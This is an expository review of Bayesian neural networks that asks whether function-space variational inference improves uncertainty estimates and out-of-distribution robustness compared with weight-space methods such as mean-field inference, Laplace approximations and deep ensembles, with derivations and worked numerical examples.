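# Does inference in function space improve the uncertainty estimates and out-of-distribution robustness of Bayesian neural networks?

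## What are Bayesian neural networks, and how is their uncertainty judged?

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) is a neural network with a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers, often millions of them, that determine its output for each input. This distribution also gives a distribution over the functions the network computes. Ordinary training searches for one good setting of the weights. A BNN keeps a range of settings, with more probability on those that agree with the data and with prior assumptions, and predicts by averaging over them. When the settings disagree about an input, the averaged prediction spreads over several answers, and this spread estimates how much uncertainty remains given the data. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, trace the approach to the work of David MacKay and Radford Neal in the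 1990s.

An ordinary classifier returns an answer for any input. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026), a doctoral thesis from the Technical University of Denmark, gives the example of a network trained to tell cats from dogs, which will label a picture of a pizza as one or the other. Nothing in ordinary training keeps the probability assigned to that label low. In a hospital, a doctor may let a wrong diagnosis pass if it comes with 95% confidence, but will look again if it comes with a warning.

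Nobody can compute the exact distribution for a network of useful size, so every practical method approximates it. Most methods work in weight space, the set of all weight settings. A newer group works in function space, the set of all input-output functions, because the functions determine the predictions. The question is whether inference in function space gives better-calibrated uncertainty and more reliable behaviour on unfamiliar or shifted inputs than weight-space variational methods and deep ensembles do.

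### From prior to prediction

Write $w$ for all the weights together, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its label and $D$ for the training set of $N$ labelled examples. The prior $p(w)$ is a distribution over weights that the modeller chooses before seeing any data. The usual choice is an independent Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on zero for every weight. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that the network with weights $w$ gives to the training labels. If the examples are independent, it is a product with one factor for each example. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights once the data are in:

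$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D \mid w) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i \mid x_i, w).$$

The denominator $p(D)$, called the evidence, is the integral of the numerator over all possible weight settings. Nobody can compute it for a large network.

The log-posterior is the log-likelihood plus the log-prior, minus a constant. The usual classification loss is the negative log-likelihood, and penalising large weights, as is common, amounts to a Gaussian prior. Ordinary training therefore looks for the peak of the posterior, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) setting, and ignores the rest of the distribution.

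A BNN uses the rest. Its predictive distribution averages the predictions of all weight settings, each in proportion to its posterior probability:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w_s).$$

A computer evaluates the sum on the right by drawing $S$ weight settings from the posterior, or from an approximation to it, running the network once with each, and averaging the resulting probabilities. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), an introductory survey, treats every quantity of interest, whether a mean, variance or interval, as an average of this kind.

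The weights affect a prediction only through the function they make the network compute. Each random draw of $w$ from the prior gives a random function, and the distribution of these functions is called the pushforward prior. The posterior over weights gives a posterior over functions in the same way.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, and more data cannot remove it. For example, a smudged digit that might be a 4 or a 9 stays ambiguous however many other digits the network has seen. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and in principle more data can remove it. A distribution over the network's weights adds an estimate of epistemic uncertainty to its predictions.

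For classification the standard way to separate them uses entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, which is zero when all the probability sits on one class and largest when it spreads evenly. The entropy of the averaged prediction splits exactly into two terms:

$$\underbrace{H\big(p(y \mid x, D)\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p(w \mid D)}\,H\big(p(y \mid x, w)\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y; w \mid x, D)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

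The last term, the mutual information between label and weights, measures how much the sampled networks disagree. Suppose a BNN consists of two equally probable networks and has to tell cats from dogs. If both give 50% to each class, their average prediction is also 50% and has an entropy of 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one gives 95% to cat and the other 5%, the average still has an entropy of 1 bit, but each network's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, so the remaining 0.71 bits are epistemic.

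Gillis and Trappenberg call the split between noise and ignorance a modelling convention, since the same variation can count as noise for one choice of model and input features and as ignorance for another. For example, adding a second measurement to the input may make some of the "noise" predictable. When only a few networks are sampled, the mutual information can understate real disagreement, because networks that each give a diffuse but different answer produce a small value.

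### Approximating the posterior

Many methods need a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and the usual one is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler):

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \int q(w) \log \frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\,dw.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. For two Gaussians of equal width, it is 0.5 when their means are one standard deviation apart and 4.5 when they are three apart. Swapping $q$ and $p$ generally changes the value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is infinite when $q$ puts probability where $p$ puts none, which is a minor issue for distributions over weights but a serious obstacle for distributions over functions.

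Mean-field variational inference (MFVI) is the standard weight-space baseline. It replaces the posterior with a simple distribution $q$, an independent Gaussian for each weight with its own mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$, and adjusts these numbers until $q$ is as close to the posterior as it can get. The KL divergence to the posterior is itself out of reach, because it contains the evidence. But it obeys an identity:

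$$\log p(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w) \,\|\, p(w)\big)}_{\text{ELBO}} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w) \,\|\, p(w \mid D)\big).$$

The left side does not depend on $q$, so raising the first part must lower the last. That first part is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), the expected fit to the data minus the divergence from the prior, and both of its terms are computable. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) turned this into a practical algorithm, Bayes by Backprop. Each step draws a random number $\varepsilon_j$ for every weight, sets $w_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \varepsilon_j$, runs the network on a batch of data and uses the gradient of the ELBO to update the means and standard deviations. This doubles the number of parameters to learn. Independent Gaussians also cannot express that one weight may rise if another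 falls, and they settle around one mode (peak) of a posterior that has many.

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that somebody has already trained. It takes the MAP setting $w^*$ and measures how sharply the log-posterior bends there, using the matrix of second derivatives, or Hessian. The approximation is then the Gaussian with the same peak and the same curvature:

$$q(w) = \mathcal{N}\big(w^*, H^{-1}\big), \qquad H = -\nabla^2_w \log p(w \mid D)\,\big|_{w = w^*}.$$

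The Laplace approximation gives the weights a narrow spread in directions where the fit deteriorates quickly and a wide spread in flat directions. It does not require retraining the network, but the Hessian of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries, so practitioners approximate it by blocks or apply the method only to the last layer. The last-layer version ignores uncertainty about the weights in earlier layers. Like mean-field variational inference (MFVI), both versions describe only one mode of the posterior.

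A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks trained separately from different random starts. Five networks is a common choice, with diminishing returns beyond that. The method has no explicit posterior, and its inventors offered it as an alternative to Bayesian methods. Later work nonetheless interprets it as a rough Bayesian average over a few points spread across several modes, rather than many points around one. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, adopt this interpretation and also build ensembles from single-mode approximations such as MFVI. Five networks need five times as much computation as one, for both training and prediction. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore advise comparing methods at equal compute, which many papers do not do, but they still treat the deep ensemble as the standard that other methods have to meet.

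Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), if run long enough, draws samples from the true posterior. It simulates a particle sliding over a landscape in which lower ground means higher posterior probability. In each round, HMC gives the particle a random push, follows its path in many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for the error in those steps. Every step needs the gradient over the entire training set, so HMC is used as a reference and rarely in practical applications. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used 512 of Google's specialised processors and up to 100,000 steps per round, so a single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the data. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) likewise confines this family of sampling methods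 mainly to small models.

To check how reliable HMC is as a reference, Izmailov and colleagues compared independent runs using a standard diagnostic that is near 1 when the runs agree. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the diagnostic was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities but much higher for some individual weights. HMC at this scale is therefore a fair guide to the true posterior's predictions, but a poorer guide to where the posterior lies in weight space.

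Gaussian processes (GPs) are distributions over functions that need no weights at all. Under a GP, the function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, with a mean function and a kernel $k(x, x')$ that states how strongly the values at two inputs go together. A common kernel depends only on distance, so that nearby inputs have similar values and distant ones are nearly independent. For regression with noise variance $\sigma^2$ and a prior mean of zero, the posterior has an exact formula. At a new input $x_*$ it is Gaussian with

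$$\text{mean } k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} \mathbf{y}, \qquad \text{variance } k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_*,$$

where $K$ holds the kernel values between training inputs, $k_*$ those between the training inputs and $x_*$, and $\mathbf{y}$ the training targets. Take one training point, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1. At the training point the variance drops to $1 - 1/1.1$, about 0.09. Far away, where the kernel value is close to zero, it climbs back to 1. Many people would like a neural network to behave like this, and by default it need not. The drawback is cost, which grows with the cube of the number of training points in the exact version.

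The function computed by a network with random weights becomes a GP as the network's layers become infinitely wide. A network of ordinary width also becomes a GP if it is linearised, which means replacing it with its first-order Taylor expansion in the weights. The output is then a linear function of the weights, so Gaussian weights give jointly Gaussian outputs. Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, build their method on the linearised network.

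### Scoring the predictions

Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the most probable class is correct, and it doesn't depend on how much probability the model gave that class. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score do depend on the probabilities, and lower is better for both. NLL is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A prediction that gave the correct label 90% has a loss of 0.11, and one that gave it 1% has a loss of 4.6, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, averaged over inputs. With two classes, a 90% prediction scores 0.02 when it is right and 1.62 when it is wrong. The maximum is 2 for any number of classes. Both NLL and the Brier score are proper scoring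 rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities.

Calibration is a narrower demand. Of all the predictions made with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its share of the $n$ predictions:

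$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\big|.$$

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence, of which 80 are correct, and 100 at 60%, of which 60 are correct. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10 in the first bin and zero in the second. Each bin holds half the predictions, so the ECE is $0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.05$. Seligmann and colleagues also report a signed version, which omits the absolute value. Here it is $-0.05$. The minus sign means the classifier is overconfident, which is more dangerous than underconfidence when someone has to decide whether to trust a prediction.

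ECE is easy to misread. If 70 of the predictions at 60% in the example were correct, each bin would have a gap of 0.10, and the ECE would be 0.10. Merging the two bins would make both average confidence and accuracy 75%, reducing the ECE to zero without changing any predictions. A model that answers 50% to every question about a balanced two-class problem also has an ECE of zero, but is useless. ECE therefore means little without accuracy and NLL. Temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by one number fitted on held-out data, further complicates comparisons. It often repairs calibration on familiar inputs with little extra computation, so a Bayesian method that beats only an uncorrected network may have achieved no more than temperature scaling would. Gillis and Trappenberg note that the apparent lead of deep ensembles also shrinks once the individual members are properly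 calibrated.

The last score measures out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means using a network's uncertainty to tell inputs of a kind absent from training apart from familiar ones. A researcher might train a network on photographs of clothing, show it a mixture of clothing and handwritten digits, and compute the entropy of each prediction. Flagging every input above some entropy threshold catches a share of the digits and wrongly flags a share of the clothes. Plotting the first share against the second for all thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. This area equals the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. Suppose three familiar inputs have entropies 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar ones have 0.5 and 0.9. The unfamiliar input has the higher entropy in five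 of the six possible pairs, all except 0.5 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the entropies. Halving every entropy in the example would not change the AUROC, but it could ruin the calibration. The AUROC is also specific to a pair of data sets, and a detector that separates clothes from digits perfectly may fail on an unfamiliar garment.

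### Detecting the unfamiliar and coping with the shifted

Papers on uncertainty often claim robustness, which can mean either OOD detection or good behaviour under distribution shift. Distribution shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the task the same, such as blur, rotation or a new hospital's scanner. A cat-and-dog classifier shown an airplane has no correct label to choose, so it should be highly uncertain. It should still label a blurred cat correctly, with its confidence reduced only as far as its accuracy has fallen on blurred images. AUROC measures OOD detection, while accuracy, NLL and ECE on the shifted inputs measure behaviour under distribution shift.

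A method can improve detection of unfamiliar classes while reducing accuracy on shifted images of familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 twice, once normally and once with outlier exposure, which adds a separate set of images and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over all classes on them. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of their tests with unseen classes, but it cut accuracy on shifted versions of the familiar classes by more than 10%. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, found that all the leading detectors they tested classified shifted images worse than a plain network did, and some lost about 15% of their accuracy under slight noise. They argue that shifted and unfamiliar images can look alike to a network, so training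 it to be uncertain about unfamiliar images also makes it uncertain about shifted ones. This conflict may be avoidable, since their own method, which trains separate components of uncertainty for the two purposes, avoided it in their experiments.

Most of these detectors were trained on auxiliary outliers, but a similar split can occur without them. Izmailov and colleagues used HMC with no auxiliary outliers, and their BNNs were good at OOD detection but surprisingly poor under distribution shift. A faithful posterior evidently does not guarantee both good OOD detection and robustness to shift.

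Rudner and colleagues, following earlier work, define reliable uncertainty as low on the training data and high on unfamiliar inputs, with scores that separate the two groups. They also want accuracy to hold up under shift where possible. In one of their tests, which rotates handwritten digits step by step, the ideal model stays accurate while its entropy rises. This ideal conflicts with calibration, because a model that still gets 95% of the rotated digits right but reports 60% confidence is underconfident and will have a high ECE.

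The boundary between the two tasks is also unclear. A 6 rotated far enough becomes a 9, and no amount of robustness can then recover the original label. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) similarly argues that a model should flag some shifted inputs because the original question no longer has a good answer for them, but it acknowledges that there is no universal definition of where this begins.

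Li and colleagues go further and doubt that a classifier's uncertainty is the right tool for detecting out-of-distribution inputs at all. It measures doubt about which known class applies, so a classifier trained on cats and dogs may be confident about an airplane that happens to share the features it uses to separate them. Their strongest argument is that with unlimited training data the posterior shrinks to a point and epistemic uncertainty vanishes, even though the classifier can still encounter airplanes. They illustrate this with a Laplace approximation on the last layer of an image network, where detection got worse as training data increased. That experiment holds the earlier layers fixed, so it does not show how a posterior over the whole network would behave. The argument about unlimited data applies to any posterior that concentrates on one function, whether it is computed over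 weights or over functions. With finite data, uncertainty away from the training inputs depends heavily on the prior, and a prior over functions can specify high uncertainty there directly.

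## Why infer functions instead of weights?

There are three main arguments for function-space inference. First, many weight settings compute the same function, so an approximation to the posterior over weights can waste its limited flexibility on duplicates. Second, it is hard to know what a Gaussian prior over weights implies about a network's behaviour, whereas a prior over functions can specify smoothness, periodicity or high variance away from the data. Third, the KL divergence from the prior is never larger between functions than between weights, so the function-space ELBO is at least as tight a bound. Even if these arguments are correct, they may bring no practical gain. The redundancy may be harmless, a carefully scaled weight prior may do as well as a function prior, and a tighter bound need not give better predictions.

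### Many weight settings, one function

Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. The weights are therefore non-identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data cannot determine them. In *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries*, Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024) count up to $d_1! \cdots d_{L-1}!$ equivalent copies of each posterior peak, where $d_1, \ldots, d_{L-1}$ are the widths of the hidden layers. A single hidden layer of 50 neurons can produce about $3 \times 10^{64}$ copies.

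Permutations are only part of the redundancy. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, use a tiny example, a linear network with one input, one output and $M$ hidden neurons:

$$f(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_{1,m}\, w_{2,m}\, x.$$

A linear network with one input, one output, a single hidden layer of $M$ neurons and no biases has $2M$ weights, but it can only compute straight lines through the origin, each described by one number, its slope. Doubling a neuron's input weight and halving its output weight leaves the line unchanged, and so does flipping the signs of both.

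Duplicate peaks in the posterior do not by themselves make predictions worse. Suppose the posterior consists of $C$ equal, well-separated copies of one peak, and the approximation $q$ matches one copy perfectly. The predictions from $q$ are then exactly right, even though its KL divergence from the posterior is $\ln C$, which is 148 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm) for 50 interchangeable neurons.

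Problems arise when the copies lie close together. Gelberg and colleagues fitted one Gaussian to an equal mixture of two, each with a standard deviation of 1. When the peaks were up to about five apart, the fit settled midway between them, even though it started on one of them. Such a fit is too wide, and it matches the data poorly, since the midpoint between two copies of a good network may be a bad network. Their analysis suggests that the problem gets worse as networks get wider. They addressed it in weight space by averaging $q$ over all permutations, which improved both the ELBO and the predictions over plain MFVI.

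Some methods approximate the weight posterior with a handful of separate networks. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2019) point out in *Function Space Particle Optimization for Bayesian Neural Networks* that each network could sit on a different peak of that posterior while all of them compute the same function. The collection would then cover the posterior well but predict no better than one network. Their method therefore pushes the networks' outputs apart instead of their weights.

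Sampling seems to suffer much less from redundancy in the weights. Kobialka and colleagues drew up to ten million posterior samples for small networks and found that the distributions of individual weights became smoother, with fewer gaps, as redundancy grew. The score for the chains' combined predictions levelled off after about 10 to 20 independent chains, and the study found no sign that larger networks ignored the data. The argument from redundancy is therefore strongest against simple approximations such as MFVI.

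### Priors over weights and priors over functions

An independent Gaussian prior with variance 1 on every weight can give a network's output a much larger spread than the training targets, which usually have a standard deviation of 1. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that with four hidden layers of 50 neurons, this prior gives the output a standard deviation of around 1,000 at the origin, because each layer multiplies the spread roughly fivefold. The usual fix is to divide each weight's prior variance by the number of inputs to its layer, which keeps the output's spread moderate at any width.

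This repair fixes the scale but gives no direct way to specify that a function should repeat every 24 hours or vary slowly. A Gaussian process (GP) does this through its kernel. *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) also allows priors with no formula, such as random piecewise constant functions, as long as a computer can sample from them. *laplax* (2025), which describes a software library for Laplace approximations, calls it "virtually impossible" to formulate a good prior on weights. It recommends GP priors especially for scientific problems, where researchers often know something about the solution in advance.

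Sun and colleagues fitted networks of several sizes to 20 points from the curve $y = x^3$. Under Bayes by Backprop, the standard weight-space algorithm, the predictions changed drastically with the size of the network. Their function-space method gave consistent predictions for all but the smaller networks. The comparison changes both the prior and the inference, so we cannot tell from it which one produced the stability.

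A prior over functions can also be used with inference over weights. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (2025) adjusts the weight priors and activation functions of a wide, shallow network until functions drawn from its prior behave like those drawn from a chosen GP. Ordinary weight-space inference can then follow.

### The KL divergence shrinks in function space

Write $f$ for the function that the weights $w$ produce. Because $w$ determines $f$, the density of the weights factors as $q(w) = q(f)\,q(w \mid f)$, and likewise for $p$. Taking the logarithm of the ratio and averaging over $q$ gives

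$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(f)\,\|\,p(f)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{q(f)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w \mid f)\,\|\,p(w \mid f)\big)\Big].$$

The last term is an average of KL divergences, so it cannot be negative, which means the function-space divergence cannot exceed the weight-space one. This is a case of the data processing inequality, the result that applying the same transformation to two random variables never makes them easier to tell apart. Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020) add in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* that the two divergences are equal if each function comes from only one weight setting.

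Suppose $f(x) = (w_1 + w_2)x$ with prior $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ on each weight, and $q$ moves the means to $+1$ and $-1$ while keeping both variances at 1. Each weight contributes 0.5 nats, so the weight-space divergence is 1 nat. But the function depends only on the sum $w_1 + w_2$, which has the distribution $\mathcal{N}(0,2)$ under both the prior and $q$, so the function-space divergence is 0. The 1 nat comes entirely from the difference $w_1 - w_2$, whose mean moves from 0 to 2 without affecting any prediction.

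The evidence and the expected fit to the data are the same in both spaces, so a smaller divergence gives the same $q$ a higher ELBO without improving its predictions. Any gain comes from training, where the optimiser may reach a different $q$ because the weight-space objective penalises some changes that the function-space objective does not.

The inequality also requires the prior and the approximation to use the same map from weights to functions. Burt and colleagues prove that the function-space divergence between a standard network and a GP prior with a full-rank kernel is infinite, so methods that use such a prior need a workaround.

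### How redundancy pushes mean-field inference back to the prior

Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022), in *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*, show how much the extra weight-space penalty can matter. Their model predicts a single number as the average of $K$ weights, $y = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k w_k$ plus noise of variance $\sigma_y^2$. Each weight has prior variance $K\sigma_0^2$, so the prediction has prior variance $\sigma_0^2$ whatever the value of $K$. Adding weights makes the model more redundant without changing what it can express. After $N$ observations, the variance of the predicted average is

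$$\text{exact: } \Big(\frac{1}{\sigma_0^2} + \frac{N}{\sigma_y^2}\Big)^{-1}, \qquad \text{mean-field: } \Big(\frac{1}{\sigma_0^2} + \frac{N}{K\sigma_y^2}\Big)^{-1}.$$

MFVI gives the variance that exact inference would give with $N/K$ observations instead of $N$. With ten observations and $\sigma_0^2 = \sigma_y^2 = 1$, the exact variance is 0.09. MFVI gives 0.5 for $K = 10$ weights and 0.99 for $K = 1000$, almost the prior variance of 1.

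Independent Gaussians could give the right variance for the average if every weight's variance shrank to 1/11 of its prior value. In weight space, this would add 0.74 nats per weight to the objective's KL penalty, or 744 nats for a thousand weights, and improve the expected fit by only about 4.5 nats. MFVI therefore leaves the variances close to their prior values. In function space, the penalty depends only on the average, so it would be 0.74 nats in total, and the same independent Gaussians would reach the exact answer. Kurle and colleagues call the difference between the two penalties the invariance gap. It is zero when the approximation equals the prior, which is why maximising the ordinary ELBO pulls the fit towards the prior. They show that similar redundancies exist inside each layer of a neural network, but they have no efficient way to compute the gap there.

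In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) find the same collapse in linear regression when all the training inputs lie along one direction. MFVI was close to the exact posterior with two weights but nearly indistinguishable from the prior with 1,024. They also prove that, for a prior with the same variance in every direction, MFVI's predictive variance is on average too high at inputs like the training data and too low at test inputs drawn equally from all directions. This only partly supports the common belief that MFVI is overconfident. As preliminary evidence from neural networks, they fitted a sine curve using hidden layers of 16 or 512 neurons, and the wider network was much less certain near the data.

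Their linear model also shows that inferring functions does not by itself prevent the collapse. Weights that are irrelevant along the training direction still affect the function elsewhere, so each weight setting gives a different function over the whole input space. The KL divergence in function space then equals the one in weight space, and independent Gaussians fail just as badly. A function-space objective would avoid the collapse only if it compared functions on a restricted set of inputs, such as those resembling the training data, and it would then leave the function unconstrained in other directions. The choice of context points, the inputs at which a method compares the network with the prior, therefore matters as much as the choice of space.

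### Missing uncertainty between clusters of data

Foong and colleagues found a limit of another kind. Suppose the training data form two clusters with a gap between them. A sensible model should be less certain in the gap. They prove that a network with one hidden layer, ReLU activations (which replace negative values with zero) and independent Gaussian weights often cannot be. If $p$ and $q$ are inputs on opposite sides of the origin, on a line through it, and $r$ lies between them and closer to the origin than either, then

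$$\mathbb{V}[f(r)] \le \mathbb{V}[f(p)] + \mathbb{V}[f(q)].$$

If the variance is 0.01 at both clusters, it is at most 0.02 at any such point in the gap, whatever the prior. A similar bound holds along certain lines parallel to an input axis.

Mean-field inference over weights can miss the uncertainty between clusters of data, mainly because the network's output is a weighted sum of the hidden neurons' values. With ReLU neurons, a fixed first layer and independent output weights, the output variance is a sum of terms that are each convex along any line through the input space, so it cannot peak between two clusters. Correlations between the output weights could make their contributions cancel near the clusters and leave the variance high between them, but a mean-field approximation has no correlations.

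To check whether the model was at fault, Foong and colleagues compared MFVI with HMC and with the GP that the network approaches at infinite width. On two clusters of points in a plane, HMC and the GP agreed closely and were much less certain in the gap than at the data, while MFVI was equally confident in both places. An earlier workshop paper, *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), reports that the linearised Laplace approximation did far better than MFVI on this kind of problem, so inference over weights can represent uncertainty in the gap if it allows correlations between weights.

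The defect can lead to poor decisions. In one test, each model started with five labelled points from a 14-dimensional data set on ship propulsion, and 50 more were added one at a time, always the input with the highest predictive variance. The GP's final error was 0.04, compared with 0.12 when the points were added at random. One-layer MFVI's final error was 0.94, compared with 0.15 for random points. Always predicting the average gives an error of about 1.

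Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, reply that this limit does not apply to deeper networks. They prove that a network with two hidden layers and independent Gaussian weights can come as close as desired to any predictive distribution that meets mild smoothness conditions, if the second layer is wide enough. They also ran HMC on networks with about 1,000 weights and fitted Gaussians to the samples, with and without correlations between weights. Dropping the correlations made the fit much worse in shallow networks but only slightly worse in deep ones. Because every chain started at a mean-field solution, the experiment shows that deep networks have posterior peaks suited to MFVI, but not that such peaks are typical.

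They cite results on ImageNet, a large image classification benchmark, in which methods with and without correlations had similar accuracy and NLL but differed more in calibration. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights that a network passes through late in training. Its version without correlations had at least twice the ECE of the version with them in both networks they list (0.046 against 0.020, and 0.057 against 0.028).

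Foong and colleagues agree that two hidden layers are enough to express any mean and variance, but dispute that training finds such a solution. In their tests on small regression problems, MFVI was often overconfident by a factor of ten in the gap, and extra depth did not help. Even when they started from weights that already showed the right uncertainty, maximising the ELBO removed it. Farquhar and colleagues concede that depth does not make MFVI match HMC on such problems, and their example of a deeper network with uncertainty in the gap depended on tuning the balance between prior and data. But they object that the variance bound does not cover classification decisions and becomes very loose in high dimensions. In a ten-dimensional box, it allows the variance inside to reach 1,024 times the average at the corners.

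The two sides mostly disagree about which evidence matters. Foong and colleagues compare predictions with a near-exact reference on small problems, while Farquhar and colleagues look mainly at scores on large problems, which have no such reference. On small regression problems, the evidence favours Foong and colleagues. Kurle and colleagues offer the most plausible reconciliation, arguing that deep mean-field networks are expressive enough but that optimising the ELBO leads away from the good solutions.

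The one-layer bound depends only on the form of the approximation, so it also applies to a function-space method that uses independent Gaussian weights. Indeed, Sun and colleagues report that their method could not produce varied enough predictions with a single hidden layer of 100 neurons. In deeper networks, the problem comes at least partly from the objective, so a function-space objective might help.

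### Where a gain can come from

Suppose someone computed the exact posterior over weights and the exact posterior over functions, with the same network and with the pushforward prior. Because the weights matter only through the function, the two calculations would give the same predictive distribution:

$$\int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw = \int p(y \mid x, f)\,p(f \mid D)\,df.$$

Moving to function space therefore does not by itself change the posterior. If a function-space method predicts better, the improvement must come from a closer approximation to this shared posterior, a different prior, or extra data.

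A closer approximation to the posterior should bring the predictions nearer to those of HMC, but this does not always improve them. The BNNs that Izmailov and colleagues sampled with HMC performed poorly under distribution shift. A different prior, such as a GP, changes the exact posterior, and a weight-space method with a matching prior could in principle gain the same benefit. The context points can also add data. If they include images from outside the training set and the prior assigns high uncertainty to them, the network is trained to be uncertain on unfamiliar inputs that an ordinary ensemble never sees.

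## How does variational inference over functions work?

Function-space variational inference keeps the ELBO of weight-space inference but writes it for functions:

$$\mathcal{L}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q(f)}\big[\log p(D \mid f)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(f) \,\|\, p(f)\big).$$

Here $p(f)$ is the prior over functions, which may be a GP, and $q(f)$ is the distribution over functions produced by the network's random weights. The method still stores a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, as in MFVI, and changes only the penalty.

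The first term is as easy to estimate as in weight space. The KL term is hard to compute for two reasons. A function has a value at each of infinitely many inputs, so a distribution over functions has no density to put into the usual KL formula. Even at a handful of inputs, the distribution of the outputs has no known formula, because the network transforms its Gaussian weights nonlinearly. *Generalized Matheron Variational Implicit Processes* (2026) still starts from this objective and describes its KL term as rarely available.

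Two algorithms made the objective practical: Sun and colleagues' functional variational BNN (fBNN, also called FVI in later papers) and Rudner and colleagues' function-space variational inference (FSVI, sometimes called TFSVI). Both compare the network with the prior at a finite set of inputs, the context points, but they differ in how they choose these points and compute the divergence there.

### From infinitely many inputs to a finite set

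Sun and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two random functions equals the supremum, or least upper bound, of the KL divergences between their values at finite sets of inputs:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(f) \,\|\, p(f)\big) = \sup_{X}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(f(X)) \,\|\, p(f(X))\big).$$

$X$ ranges over all finite sets of inputs, and $f(X)$ is the list of function values at those inputs. The proof starts from a general definition of the KL divergence between two distributions. This definition divides the possible outcomes into finitely many events, computes the KL divergence between the resulting discrete distributions, and takes the supremum over all such divisions. Any event that has a probability under a random function depends on the function's values at no more than countably many inputs. The divergences computed on larger and larger finite subsets of those inputs therefore come arbitrarily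 close to the full divergence.

In the straight-line model $f(x) = w_1 + w_2 x$ with prior $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ on each weight, $q$ might move the means to 1 and 2 while keeping both variances at 1. At $x = 0$, the function value is $w_1$, and the divergence between $q$ and the prior is 0.5. At $x = 1$, the value has mean 3 and variance 2 under $q$, and the divergence is 2.25. Any two different inputs together give 2.5. A third input adds nothing because two values determine a line, so the supremum over finite sets of inputs is 2.5. With a typical GP prior, the divergence from a network has no upper bound and is therefore infinite, but a small enough set of inputs usually keeps the training objective finite.

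### Why fBNN samples its context points

Putting the theorem into the ELBO turns training into a game in which one player chooses $q$ to maximise the objective and the other chooses the context points $X$ to minimise it. Generative adversarial networks are trained similarly, with one network producing fake images and another learning to spot them. Sun and colleagues tried this by updating the network and the context points at the same time with gradient steps, but the resulting model generalised badly.

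Their explanation is that the inputs where $q$ differs most from the prior tend to lie near the training data, because the data constrain the function most there. They also show that the divergence between the exact posterior and the prior equals the divergence at the training inputs alone, so adding other inputs cannot increase it. But only the KL term in the objective depends on the prior, so if all the context points are near the training data, the objective does not encourage the network to follow the prior elsewhere.

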